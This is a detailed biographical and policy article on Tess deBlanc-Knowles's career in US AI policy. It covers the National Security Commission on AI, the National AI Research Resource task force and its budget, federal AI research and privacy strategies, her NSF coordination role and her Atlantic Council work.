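# Tess deBlanc-Knowles: a career in US artificial intelligence policy

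## Education, defense posts and the National Security Commission on AI

Tess deBlanc-Knowles is a former US policy official who works on artificial intelligence (AI). She is senior director of the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, a group of five programs at the Washington think tank, according to her staff biography, *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*. She came to AI from security policy rather than computer science. Her master's degree, from Georgetown University, is in security studies, and she majored in international and area studies as an undergraduate at Washington University in St. Louis.

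Before working on AI, deBlanc-Knowles was chief of staff at the Atlantic Council and held posts at US Special Operations Command, the military command in charge of special forces, and in the Pentagon office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The National Science Foundation (NSF) listed these posts when it gave her a new job in December 2023, and AFCEA's *Tess DeBlanc-Knowles*, a biography on the defense technology association's site, lists them in the same order. Neither source gives dates, or clear job titles for the two defense posts. If the list runs from latest to earliest, the Pentagon post came first and the Atlantic Council last. That would fit what she said in a 2024 interview, Federal News Network's *The National Science Foundation organizes around artificial intelligence*, though it doesn't prove the order. She said she started in national security and moved into AI about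 five years earlier. Her government jobs seem to leave no gap between 2019 and 2023, so all three posts very probably ended by 2019.

| Post | Dates | What is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon office for countering weapons of mass destruction | Before 2019 | No dates given; order inferred |
| US Special Operations Command | Before 2019 | No dates given; order inferred |
| Atlantic Council, chief of staff | Before 2019 | No dates given; order inferred |
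| National Security Commission on AI, director for research and analysis | About 2019 to 2021 | Exact start and end |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, senior policy advisor | About 2021 to late 2023 | Exact start and end; NSF says "more than two-year" |
| NSF, strategic advisor for technology policy and strategy | Held in December 2023 | Start and end |
| NSF, special assistant to the director for AI | From December 12, 2023 | End; year inferred from the executive order that NSF mentions |
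| Atlantic Council Technology Programs, senior director | Current | Her biography gives no start date |

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. NSF, one of those agencies, pays for much of the university research in the United States outside defense and medicine. Staff often move between such bodies on a detail, a temporary assignment to another office during which the home agency remains their employer. DeBlanc-Knowles's time at OSTP appears to have been a detail. AFCEA calls it a two-year "assignment" and lists the National Security Commission directly before NSF in her career, which would make sense if NSF already employed her while she worked at the White House.

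### The National Security Commission and its staff

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defense law. It was a temporary advisory body of 15 commissioners, with no power to spend or regulate. NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes the commission's mandate as recommending to the president and Congress how to advance AI and related technologies for national security and defense. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

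A full-time staff worked for the commissioners under an executive director, Yll Bajraktari. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked federal departments for detailing civilian and military personnel to the project and described two years of meetings with hundreds of people in government, companies, universities and civil society. The commissioners published their recommendations in batches because, as NSCAI explained, a single assessment of such a fast-moving technology would have made little sense. They also voted on the recommendations, and in July 2020 they unanimously approved a batch of 35, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations*.

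DeBlanc-Knowles was on the NSCAI staff by November 2019. Her biographies give her title as director for research and analysis. The commission's *Staff List*, published with the final report, names her as one of 29 people under the heading "Research and Analysis". The names are in alphabetical order without individual titles, so the list confirms that she worked in the group but not whether she ran all of it.

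The subjects she worked on at the commission are harder to establish. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists the commissioners but no staff authors, and the research chapter of the final report has no byline. The best clue is her next job, co-chairing a task force that the commission had proposed. It is reasonable to guess that she worked on that proposal, but that is not enough to credit her with a chapter.

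The final report appeared in March 2021 and ran to 750 pages, according to the American Institute of Physics. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work conceded that much about AI's power and limits remained unknown, but argued that the big decisions could not wait. The commissioners wanted $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025. They also treated immigration as a security matter. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted their proposal to give a green card to everyone who earns an AI doctorate at an accredited US university.

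NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the action plan for the report's eleventh chapter, concluded that the United States still led the world in AI but that the foundations were weakening. Professors and graduate students were leaving for companies, and the supply of trained people was not keeping up with demand. Two of the proposed remedies, a shared national research resource and a steep rise in federal research funding, recur in deBlanc-Knowles's later work.

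### A shared research resource

The case for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began with the cost of advanced AI research, which needed a great deal of computing power and large, carefully prepared data sets. Private companies held most of both. In March 2020 NSCAI estimated that the computing for a leading-edge model cost tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those sums are tiny by 2026 standards, but they already shut out most academic researchers. The commissioners expected this to make universities worse at training the next generation and to shift the country's research toward whatever had a market.

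They proposed a platform that would give researchers and students computing power, government data sets ready for machine learning, teaching tools and technical support. Researchers would run their computations on the platform, and the data would stay there. The commissioners asked Congress for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot, and for a task force led jointly by NSF and OSTP. The task force would have 180 days to write a roadmap settling which agency would own the resource, who would govern it, what it would offer and how to keep paying for it. The commissioners' memo cites a similar call from 22 universities, led by Stanford.

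Congress approved the task force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defense law, but allowed 18 months for the roadmap instead of 180 days. The same act created an office inside OSTP to coordinate federal AI research. DeBlanc-Knowles later worked in that office and co-chaired the task force, which designed the NAIRR. In its final report, written before the task force started, the commission asked Congress to fund the roadmap as soon as it was ready, at an initial $30 million a year plus contributions from companies.

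### From $1 billion to $32 billion

NSCAI started with a modest funding proposal. In March 2020 it recommended doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research and development to $2 billion in fiscal year 2021 (October 2020 through September 2021). The commission noted that in 2018 NSF had funded $165 million of core AI research but left unfunded another $185 million in proposals that its reviewers rated highly. NSF would get the largest share of the new money, $450 million, and the commissioners insisted that agencies spend the increase on new work rather than relabeled existing projects.

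A year later, NSCAI expanded its recommendation from one doubling to a doubling every year, telling Congress to start from the roughly $1 billion spent in fiscal year 2020 and reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. Six annual doublings from 2020 would give about $64 billion, while $32 billion takes only five. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix, resolves the mismatch by starting its schedule with $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, which leaves out 2021.

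| Fiscal year | Doubling every year from 2020 | NSCAI's schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $1 billion | $1 billion (starting figure) |
| 2021 | $2 billion | No target; the president had requested $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 2023 | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 2024 | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| 2025 | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $64 billion | $32 billion |

The likely reason is that that fiscal year was almost half over by March 2021. The five scheduled years total $62 billion, and the appendix labels all its figures initial estimates.

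The case for the larger number is weaker than the case for the first doubling. A backlog of $185 million in good proposals justifies hundreds of millions of dollars in new grants, but not $32 billion. In 2020 the commissioners had also said they wanted to build capacity gradually and avoid flooding the field, which is hard to reconcile with a 32-fold increase in six years.

One defense of the target is that existing grant programs were never supposed to absorb all of the money. Some would pay for fellowships, research institutes and shared infrastructure, and some would go through a proposed National Technology Foundation, a new agency for turning science into usable technology. The commissioners also listed subjects they thought companies might neglect, including methods for testing AI systems, resistance to attack and the protection of personal privacy. That explains why the government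 should pay for more research, but not why the right amount was $32 billion.

Congress provided far less than the $16 billion on the schedule. Federal spending on AI research outside defense was about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, roughly a fifth of that amount, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Spending still grew roughly 27 percent a year from 2020, which is fast for a research budget. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. In *AI innovation*, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) credit decades of federal spending on basic research with laying the foundation for the US lead.

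### The race with China and the commissioners' employers

Critics of the National Security Commission objected to its membership and to how it described the problem. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* counted commissioners from Google, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and In-Q-Tel, a venture investor with ties to the CIA, but none from a privacy or civil rights group. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security* that the same few people kept appearing on such bodies. Schmidt had already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group founded in 2016. Suchman saw a coalition with a strong interest in promoting Silicon Valley.

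The commission's membership matters more because of how its final report describes China. The report says the United States "must win the AI competition", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times. When a rival's progress becomes the reason to spend, restraint starts to look like defeat. Some of the commissioners describing that rival worked for companies that stood to gain from the spending.

NSCAI's *Final Report* rejects the comparison with the space race in its opening lines, and VentureBeat reported that the commissioners wanted dialogue with China alongside competition. NSCAI stressed that a varied group of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals had reached consensus across party lines. Its staff also met with critics of military and police uses of AI, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, but these critics had no vote on the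 commission. Although the commissioners named transparency as a guiding principle, they held their first public meeting, which Broadband Breakfast covered in July 2020, only after a court ruled that they had to open their meetings.

The research proposals involved a conflict of interest. The NAIRR plan relied on cloud computing through partnerships with companies instead of a government data center, and four commissioners came from potential suppliers (Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services). That is a good reason to scrutinize the contracts, but a weaker reason to reject the resource itself, which would also have helped universities compete with those companies' laboratories.

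## The White House years: a research resource, a research plan and a privacy strategy

For more than two years, until late 2023, deBlanc-Knowles was a senior policy advisor in the National AI Initiative Office, the coordinating office Congress had created inside OSTP. She was on detail from NSF, according to a biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

At the White House, she worked on three documents: the design for the NAIRR, a national plan for AI research and a strategy for analyzing data without exposing the people in it. All three have many authors, and her biographies credit her with leading or overseeing the work rather than writing particular passages. They differ on the details. NSF credits her with "overseeing" the development of the research plan, while AFCEA says she "led" it.

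### From staff member to co-chair

The NAIRR Task Force first met in July 2021. Lynne Parker, director of the National AI Initiative Office, co-chaired it for OSTP. Erwin Gianchandani co-chaired it for NSF until October 2021, when Manish Parashar, head of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, replaced him.

DeBlanc-Knowles started on the staff of the NAIRR Task Force, which listed her first among six staff and contributors in its May 2022 interim report but did not give her start date (NAIRR Task Force, 2022). She became co-chair in August 2022, when Parker left. Parashar publicly welcomed her on September 12, according to the White House's *Readout of the Ninth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2022).

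By then the task force had held eight of its eleven public meetings and published its general vision, so the basic idea mostly predates her time as co-chair, but several practical choices were still open. In September the members agreed that researchers without federal grants needed a way to access the resource. The White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022) records that in October they backed a quick pilot and were still debating how to protect sensitive data and what kind of agency should house the resource.

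A majority approved the final report on January 13, 2023. In Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), deBlanc-Knowles conceded that the group had perhaps missed some items but was confident that the plan was "a strong framework for further action". She also said that the NAIRR should make research tools cheaper and easier to access, especially for underrepresented researchers. That remark repeats a sentence of the final report almost word for word, so it is better evidence of the group's position than of her own.

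### The task force's mandate

Congress had asked the task force to judge whether a shared research resource was feasible and advisable, in addition to producing the roadmap. As a federal advisory committee, the task force could recommend a resource but not build one. Its twelve members, counting the co-chairs, came equally from government, universities and private organizations. They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud.

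NSCAI had argued for the resource mainly on grounds of national competitiveness. The NAIRR Task Force kept that argument and added one about who gets to do AI research. Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), noted that Black graduates earned about 2 percent of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents in 2020, and Hispanic graduates 7 percent. It argued that a less diverse field produces narrower ideas and more biased systems.

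Scarce computing can explain only part of that imbalance. According to the task force, women earned about 20 percent of doctorates both in AI and in computer science as a whole. If expensive hardware were the main barrier, women's share would probably be lower in AI than in the rest of the field.

### How the resource would work

The members separated strategy from daily operations. A steering committee of senior officials from the agencies that fund AI research would set the direction, chaired by the director of the National AI Initiative Office. One agency would be the administrative home, with a program office of eight to ten people. That office would hire an outside organization, the "operating entity", to run the resource from day to day. The interim report had also proposed a board of directors, but the members dropped it because two overseers could give conflicting orders.

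A majority of the task force chose NSF to house the resource, citing its ties to researchers in every science and its experience in paying for shared computing. These are good reasons, but both co-chairs came from NSF. Parashar worked there, and deBlanc-Knowles was on detail from the agency.

Universities, national laboratories and companies would compete for federal money to supply computing, data, software and training, so the operating entity would not own most of the computers. Users would reach everything through one website with a single login. At full size, the NAIRR would have at least 18 suppliers and at least one supercomputer able to train an AI model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The members settled the October debate on security by proposing an open zone for ordinary research and a secure zone for material such as health records and confidential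 government statistics.

The main users would be researchers, teachers and students in the United States. They could come from universities, nonprofits, government agencies, federally funded research centers, or small companies with federal research grants. Larger companies would get limited access, and only for research in the public interest.

Agencies could attach computing credits to the research grants they award, and other applicants would request computing time from the operating entity. A teacher who wanted about $1,000 worth of computing for a class would fill in a simple form and get an answer within two weeks, while a large project would need a full proposal for a review panel that met every quarter. Users could buy more computing time if there was spare capacity.

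Every user would take yearly training in privacy and civil rights. An ethics advisory board would help the operating entity write criteria for judging research proposals and data sets, and a public registry would list each project's team, data and methods. In the interim report, the members had also wanted affected communities to review the riskier data sets, but the ethics section of the final report leaves out that step.

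The NAIRR Task Force divided the work into four phases:

1. Congress provides the money, and the program office picks the operating entity within about 12 months.
2. The operating entity hires staff, builds the website and brings in the first suppliers.
3. Basic service opens within nine months of the operating entity's selection, or 21 months after the start.
4. The resource reaches steady operation by the fourth year and replaces about a third of its equipment every two years.

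A pilot on existing machines, which NSF went on to launch in 2024, would serve researchers in the meantime.

### The $2.6 billion budget

| Item | Cost per year | Six-year cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $60 million ($70 million in the first year) | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
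| Total | $440 million ($450 million in the first year) | $2.65 billion |

The task force gave the total as about $2.6 billion. Its draft bill would have authorized $440 million a year for six years.

The members based their estimate on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Meeting all the demand in those years would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53,000 each. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 users over six years. Yet the members aimed for enough capacity to give 150,000 people 1,000 hours a year each on a machine with four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing.

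The goal is about three and a half times as many users as the past cost per user would support, and the $2.25 billion also has to pay for data and training. Cheaper hardware could close part of the gap, and a student in a class needs far less than a working researcher.

### The objection from AI Now and Data & Society

The best-known criticism came in October 2021, before the task force had a design, when the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two institutes that study the social effects of technology, sent it joint comments. They argued that a public program that rented computing from the large cloud companies would pass tax money to those companies and could make researchers more dependent on them. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported that the two institutes wanted the launch paused. In a summary of their comments, the institutes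 concluded that the project "falls far short" of democratizing AI. A related worry was that wider access would spread harmful research as well as useful research.

The task force did hear from people close to the critics. danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke at its meeting on civil rights in December 2021, and members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now. The final report does not reply directly to the joint comments, but the design it proposes partly addresses them. No supplier could receive an award of more than $200 million, each funding round had to include at least six awards, and companies would compete with universities and national laboratories. The members relied on the ethics board, the vetting of data and the public registry to deal with harmful research.

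The funding rules make it hard for one company to dominate the resource, but cloud companies as a group could still take a large share because the members set no limit on commercial suppliers. Moore's seat also repeated, on a smaller scale, the conflict of interest at NSCAI. Publicly owned supercomputers would keep more of the resource under public control, though their builders would still have to buy chips from a company. But a pause would leave academics dependent on whatever computing their universities could afford or companies chose to give them.

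The safeguards against harmful research are harder to assess because the members left the review criteria to the operating entity. The plan would allow either a strict review or a lax one.

The objection continued after the task force ended. In April 2024, after the pilot had begun, AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, expressed skepticism about the project's goals in an interview for Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

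### The 2023 research plan

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2023 Update* sets out which AI research the government should support. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates the science agencies, published it in May 2023. Congress requires a new version every three years.

The first plan, from 2016, had seven strategies. The 2019 version added an eighth, and the 2023 version kept all eight and added a ninth.

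| Strategy in the 2023 plan | First appeared |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Long-term investment in fundamental and responsible AI research | 2016 |
| 2. Methods for people and AI to work together | 2016 |
| 3. Ethical, legal and social implications | 2016 |
| 4. Safety and security of AI systems | 2016 |
| 5. Shared public data sets and testing environments | 2016 |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks for measuring AI | 2016 |
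| 7. Needs of the AI research workforce | 2016 |
| 8. Partnerships between government and the private sector | 2019 |
| 9. International collaboration in AI research | 2023 |

The government had asked for public comments before the update. In *Response to Request for Information* (2022), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, researchers from Princeton, Microsoft Research and Cornell suggested ways to direct resources to social problems such as inequality. In 2023 the agencies added the word "responsible" to the first strategy and gave more attention to fairness throughout, though this doesn't prove that the researchers' comments caused the change.

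On safety, the agencies wanted research into testing AI systems, verifying that they work as intended and protecting them from attacks, such as tampering with their training data. They also acknowledged a possible existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The 2016 plan had already called for research on keeping self-modifying systems safe. The new plan guides what agencies fund, but it has no budget of its own and puts no obligations on AI companies.

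The new ninth strategy covers joint work on trustworthy AI, international standards, researcher exchanges, and shared problems such as health and the environment. The tone is far from NSCAI's language about winning a competition with China, partly because NSCAI was advising on defense and this plan is mostly about civilian research.

The NAIRR Task Force, another part of deBlanc-Knowles's work, also supported international cooperation within limits. It heard speakers from Canada, France, Japan, Britain and Brazil in July 2022, and it recommended working with similar projects abroad once the NAIRR was fully running. But it wanted the NAIRR's operating entity to obey export controls and deny access to sanctioned countries, organizations and people.

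### The privacy strategy

Some of the most useful data for research, such as medical records, is also the data people have most reason to keep private. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people share data or compute on it while limiting what others can learn about individuals. DeBlanc-Knowles led OSTP's work on these technologies, according to the IAPP. That work resulted in the *National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics*, which the National Science and Technology Council published in March 2023. NSF calls it the country's first strategy on the subject.

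One of these methods, secure multiparty computation, would, for example, let three hospitals find their total number of cases of a disease without any of them revealing its own count. They know that the total is below 100, so they agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each hospital splits its count into three pieces, picking two at random and choosing the third so that the pieces add up to the true count. If Hospital A has 12 cases and picks 45 and 81, its third piece is 86, because 45 + 81 + 86 = 212, which ends in 12. It keeps the first piece and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own counts.

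| | True count (secret) | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| Hospital B | 30 | 70 | 22 | 38 |
| Hospital C | 18 | 9 | 64 | 45 |
| Sum, last two digits | 60 | 24 | 67 | 69 |

Each hospital adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums are 24, 67 and 69, which add up to 160. The last two digits give the right total, 60. Hospital A has seen one random-looking piece from each of the others and can work out that B and C have 48 cases between them, but not how many each has.

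The method has limits. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract them from 60 and learn that C has 18. A hospital that lies about its count will make the total wrong without anyone noticing. If the hospitals repeat the calculation after one new patient arrives and the total rises to 61, anyone who knows about the patient's visit also learns the diagnosis. Differential privacy, another of these technologies, reduces that risk by adding a small random error to published results, which makes them somewhat less accurate. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared AI model by exchanging model updates while patient records stay at each hospital.

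The strategy's five priorities are rules for responsible use, research, moving methods from the laboratory into practice, training, and international cooperation. The emphasis on practice makes sense because researchers worked out the basic mathematics of secure multiparty computation in the 1980s. Slow computation, a shortage of people who could set the method up, and uncertainty about whether it satisfied privacy law held back its use.

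A more basic objection is that these tools protect the inputs to a calculation but leave open whether anyone should do the calculation. An insurer could use them to learn which neighborhoods to avoid without seeing a patient's record. The agencies partly anticipated this objection by including civil rights, as well as privacy, among the strategy's guiding principles. But the strategy has no legal force over insurers, so preventing such a use would still take a law or a regulator.

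## The National Science Foundation: coordinating AI policy and explaining it in public

DeBlanc-Knowles became special assistant for AI to NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan on December 12, 2023, shortly after her White House assignment ended. She led on AI matters in his office, joined the agency's leadership team and oversaw NSF's work under Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden had signed that October. According to NSF, she also kept her post as a strategic advisor in the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which helps researchers turn their results into products.

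NSF needed a coordinator because AI funding had spread across the agency. It used to fund AI almost entirely through its computer science directorate, deBlanc-Knowles told Federal News Network in early 2024, but by then all eight directorates were funding AI projects. Her job was to keep those efforts aligned and make sure NSF met the order's deadlines. Chief data officer Dorothy Aronson had become NSF's chief AI officer a month earlier, according to FedScoop's *NSF picks former OSTP policy adviser for new AI role*.

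### NSF's tasks under Executive Order 14110

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation to the board that oversees NSF, deBlanc-Knowles and Littman (2024) listed six tasks that the order gave directly to the agency. Michael Littman ran NSF's division for information and intelligent systems. Three of the tasks had results that are easy to count.

| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Launch a pilot of the NAIRR within 90 days | Launched in January 2024 |
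| Fund one Regional Innovation Engine focused on AI | Seven of the first ten Engines, announced in January 2024, had a significant focus on applying AI |
| Establish four new AI institutes | The total rose from 25 in February 2024 to 27 by March 2025 |

The other three were to fund a network of researchers working on privacy-enhancing technologies, prioritize developing those technologies, and prioritize AI education and training. NSF also had to help other departments build test facilities, train scientists and write a global agenda for AI research.

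The Engines are regional partnerships that try to build an industry around local research. Each gets $15 million over two years and can receive up to $160 million over ten. One in North Dakota combines sensors, crop genetics and climate models to improve farming. This task required little new work from NSF, which announced the winners three months after Biden signed the order and must have started choosing them well before that.

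The institutes took longer. According to an NSF presentation, the agency was still two short of the required four in March 2025. By then the requirement no longer applied, because President Trump had revoked the order on January 20, his first day back in office. The NAIRR pilot continued anyway, and Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, supported it.

It is unclear whether deBlanc-Knowles was still at NSF when the order ended. Her Atlantic Council biography describes the NSF job, but neither it nor any other public biography gives the date she left.

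### Testimony to Congress

On February 6, 2024, deBlanc-Knowles testified before the research and technology subcommittee and the energy subcommittee of the House science committee. She spoke for NSF, so her written testimony is better evidence of the agency's position than of her own.

deBlanc-Knowles (2024) wrote in *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* that NSF was spending more than $800 million a year on AI research, education and infrastructure. She called the 25 National AI Research Institutes the agency's flagship effort in research aimed at practical problems. They had cost $500 million since 2020, with other agencies and companies paying part of it. The University of Oklahoma leads an institute working on trustworthy AI for weather forecasting, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads one that automates making new molecules.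 About two-thirds of NSF's small-business research awards in fiscal year 2023, worth roughly $80 million, went to start-ups working on AI.

She described two programs on safety. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funds basic research into AI systems with guarantees of safe behavior, so that safety is part of the design from the start, as it is with bridges. Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies, which had $16 million and five philanthropic partners, covers the ethical, legal and social side of technology.

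That $16 million equals 2 percent of NSF's yearly AI spending, but it is a poor measure of safety spending because the second program covers much more than AI safety and several other NSF programs also paid for safety research. DeBlanc-Knowles gave no dollar figure for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and no total for safety, so the subcommittees could not have worked out the share from her testimony.

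On a web page called *Super Intelligence*, NSF now says it invests over $700 million a year. The page's title follows a September 2026 executive order that directed the agency to use that term. The lower figure may mean a cut, but both figures are rounded minimums and may cover different things.

Members of both parties at the hearing supported the NAIRR, according to the Computing Research Association's *House Science Committee Examines How Federal Science Agencies Can Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The NAIRR has still received far less money than its designers asked for.

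### The NAIRR pilot and its budget

NSF launched the pilot with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. It was supposed to run for two years as a test of the full resource. Researchers and teachers could apply for computing time, data, models and training, and NSF gave early priority to work on safe and trustworthy AI, health care, the environment and infrastructure.

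NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects in the pilot's first round, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*. The number had passed 490 by the time NSF was planning a center to run a lasting version, FedScoop reported, and 14 agencies and 28 private partners were contributing. By September 2026 it was over 800, according to NSF. Bruch (2026) wrote in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The higher figure may include teachers who used the pilot for classes.

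Some of the computing is donated. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had promised one million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, equivalent to running about 114 chips around the clock for a year. The NAIRR Task Force's goal for 150,000 users works out to 600 million chip-hours a year, so even allowing for faster chips, the donation covers a tiny part of it.

The cash budget is also small. The task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. The NAIRR was getting about $30 million a year as of fiscal year 2026, deBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan wrote in their chapter of the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). That is 7 percent of the recommended amount. DeBlanc-Knowles co-chaired the task force and has an interest in pointing out the shortfall, but closing it would take about $400 million in donations every year. The National Security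 Commission suggested the same $30 million as a starting annual budget in 2021.

| | Task force plan | NAIRR in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total federal funding per year | About $433 million | About $30 million |
| Running the resource, per year | $60 million | $7 million |

The second row refers to an operations center that NSF announced on September 1, 2026. The pilot had been due to expire that January, and the center is part of the effort to make it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years. The center will run a single website for users, connect the suppliers and provide training. Those were the main duties of the "operating entity"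 in the task force's design, so NSF has kept much of the structure at about 12 percent of the planned cost.

Bipartisan bills to write the NAIRR into law had not passed when FedScoop reported on plans for the center. Without such a law, the NAIRR depends heavily on what NSF can set aside for it each year.

In 2021, AI Now and Data & Society objected that cloud companies would be enriched and that the project would depend on them. With so little federal money and so much donated computing, enrichment now looks like a less serious problem and dependence a more serious one. The task force's limits on awards would stop one company from winning most of the contracts, but they can't require donors to keep giving.

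### What she said about reasoning

In her interview with Federal News Network, deBlanc-Knowles argued that much basic research remained to be done on abilities such as perception, learning and especially reasoning, even though chatbots had become impressive. Researchers also had to find ways to make AI reliable, align its behavior with human values and keep testing it after release. She said this would get harder as people combined several AI systems into larger ones. Asked whether she believed the AI-written answers at the top of Google searches, she said she sometimes did but liked to double-check.

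The host, Tom Temin, suggested that language models were closer to mimicry than reason and asked whether an AI could ever reason. DeBlanc-Knowles replied that nobody yet knew whether one could reason as humans do. She said companies had "no market incentive" to invest in that question, so NSF was investing in it. She thought the next breakthrough might come from something other than large machine-learning models.

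The claim about incentives was wrong if it meant that companies would not pay to make AI better at reasoning. Google researchers had already shown in 2022 that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their steps. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had their own.

Developers train such a model partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises. The model makes many attempts, writing out its working each time, and the training makes it more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. When someone later asks it a hard question, it works through the problem at length before answering. By late 2026, models of this kind were often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had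 solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Customers will pay for these abilities, which provides the incentive deBlanc-Knowles thought was missing. These are also large machine-learning models, so her guess about where the next breakthrough might come from hasn't proved correct either, though she offered it only as a possibility.

On a narrower reading, she may still be right that the scientific question about human-like reasoning has little commercial value, because a company can sell a model that gets the right answer without knowing whether its steps resemble human thought. But she was also talking about building more capable systems, and companies have proved her wrong about that. Her concern about reliability and alignment has held up much better, since developers still can't guarantee how their most capable models will behave.

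### The case for public funding without that claim

The development of reasoning models does support an older part of her argument. In the same interview, she credited NSF with helping to develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. Companies now use this method to train reasoning models, but NSF funded the research long before there were any such models to sell. On this view, public money matters most when a method is still far from a product.

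Federal grants were one important source of modern AI among several. In their 2026 chapter, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan trace deep learning and reinforcement learning to federally funded university laboratories. But Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and some of the key work on neural networks took place in Canada.

A stronger case depends on who benefits from the research. A company that finds a better way to train a reasoning model can keep the method secret and charge for the results. If it develops a good public test of reliability, its rivals can use the test for free, and its own model might fail it. Companies fund some safety research, partly because customers avoid unreliable products, but they have less reason to look for harms to people who aren't their customers or to help outsiders check their claims. So they will probably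 do less of this work than the public needs, even when AI is very profitable.

DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan make the related argument in the Atlantic Council report that poor access to computing holds back research that has no direct commercial payoff, including work on security and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to a Stanford report they cite, university researchers who have AI chips typically have one to eight, while industry researchers may have thousands.

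According to NSF, it put $75 million and NVIDIA put $77 million into fully open AI models for science that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI is developing. The public money helps give outside researchers models they can study far more closely than those they can reach only through a company's website. Companies will sometimes pay for open research too, as NVIDIA did, especially if they sell the chips needed for it.

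Grants may not be the best remedy. Congress could instead require AI companies to pay for independent testing. Government funding also has its own biases. Government Executive reported that in April 2025 NSF began canceling grants that the Department of Government Efficiency had judged too focused on diversity, including some for detecting deepfakes. A year earlier, deBlanc-Knowles and Littman had told NSF's board that the agency was supporting research on deepfake detection.

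Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since told the House science committee that total federal research funding will fall in 2027 while $5 billion goes to AI in science, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Spending on AI as a tool for scientists could speed up discoveries but fund little of the reliability research that deBlanc-Knowles called for in 2024.

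## The Atlantic Council: technology programs, a 2026 commission and her own arguments

DeBlanc-Knowles returned to the Atlantic Council, where she had once been chief of staff, as senior director of its technology programs, probably in the second half of 2025. The earliest item the Atlantic Council lists under her name is a November 2025 discussion of US deals with Saudi Arabia. She also wasn't in the group, including Brookie and Herr, that published reactions to President Trump's AI Action Plan in July 2025, but that is weak evidence because a think tank doesn't ask everyone to comment on everything.

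She oversees five programs. The largest may be the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which has more than three dozen staff in 17 countries and investigates online activity using publicly available evidence. The GeoTech Center works on technology and data policy, and the Cyber Statecraft Initiative works on cybersecurity. The Democracy + Tech Initiative studies how companies and governments design, fund and govern digital technology. The newest, the Capacity Building Initiative, supports others doing this kind of work.

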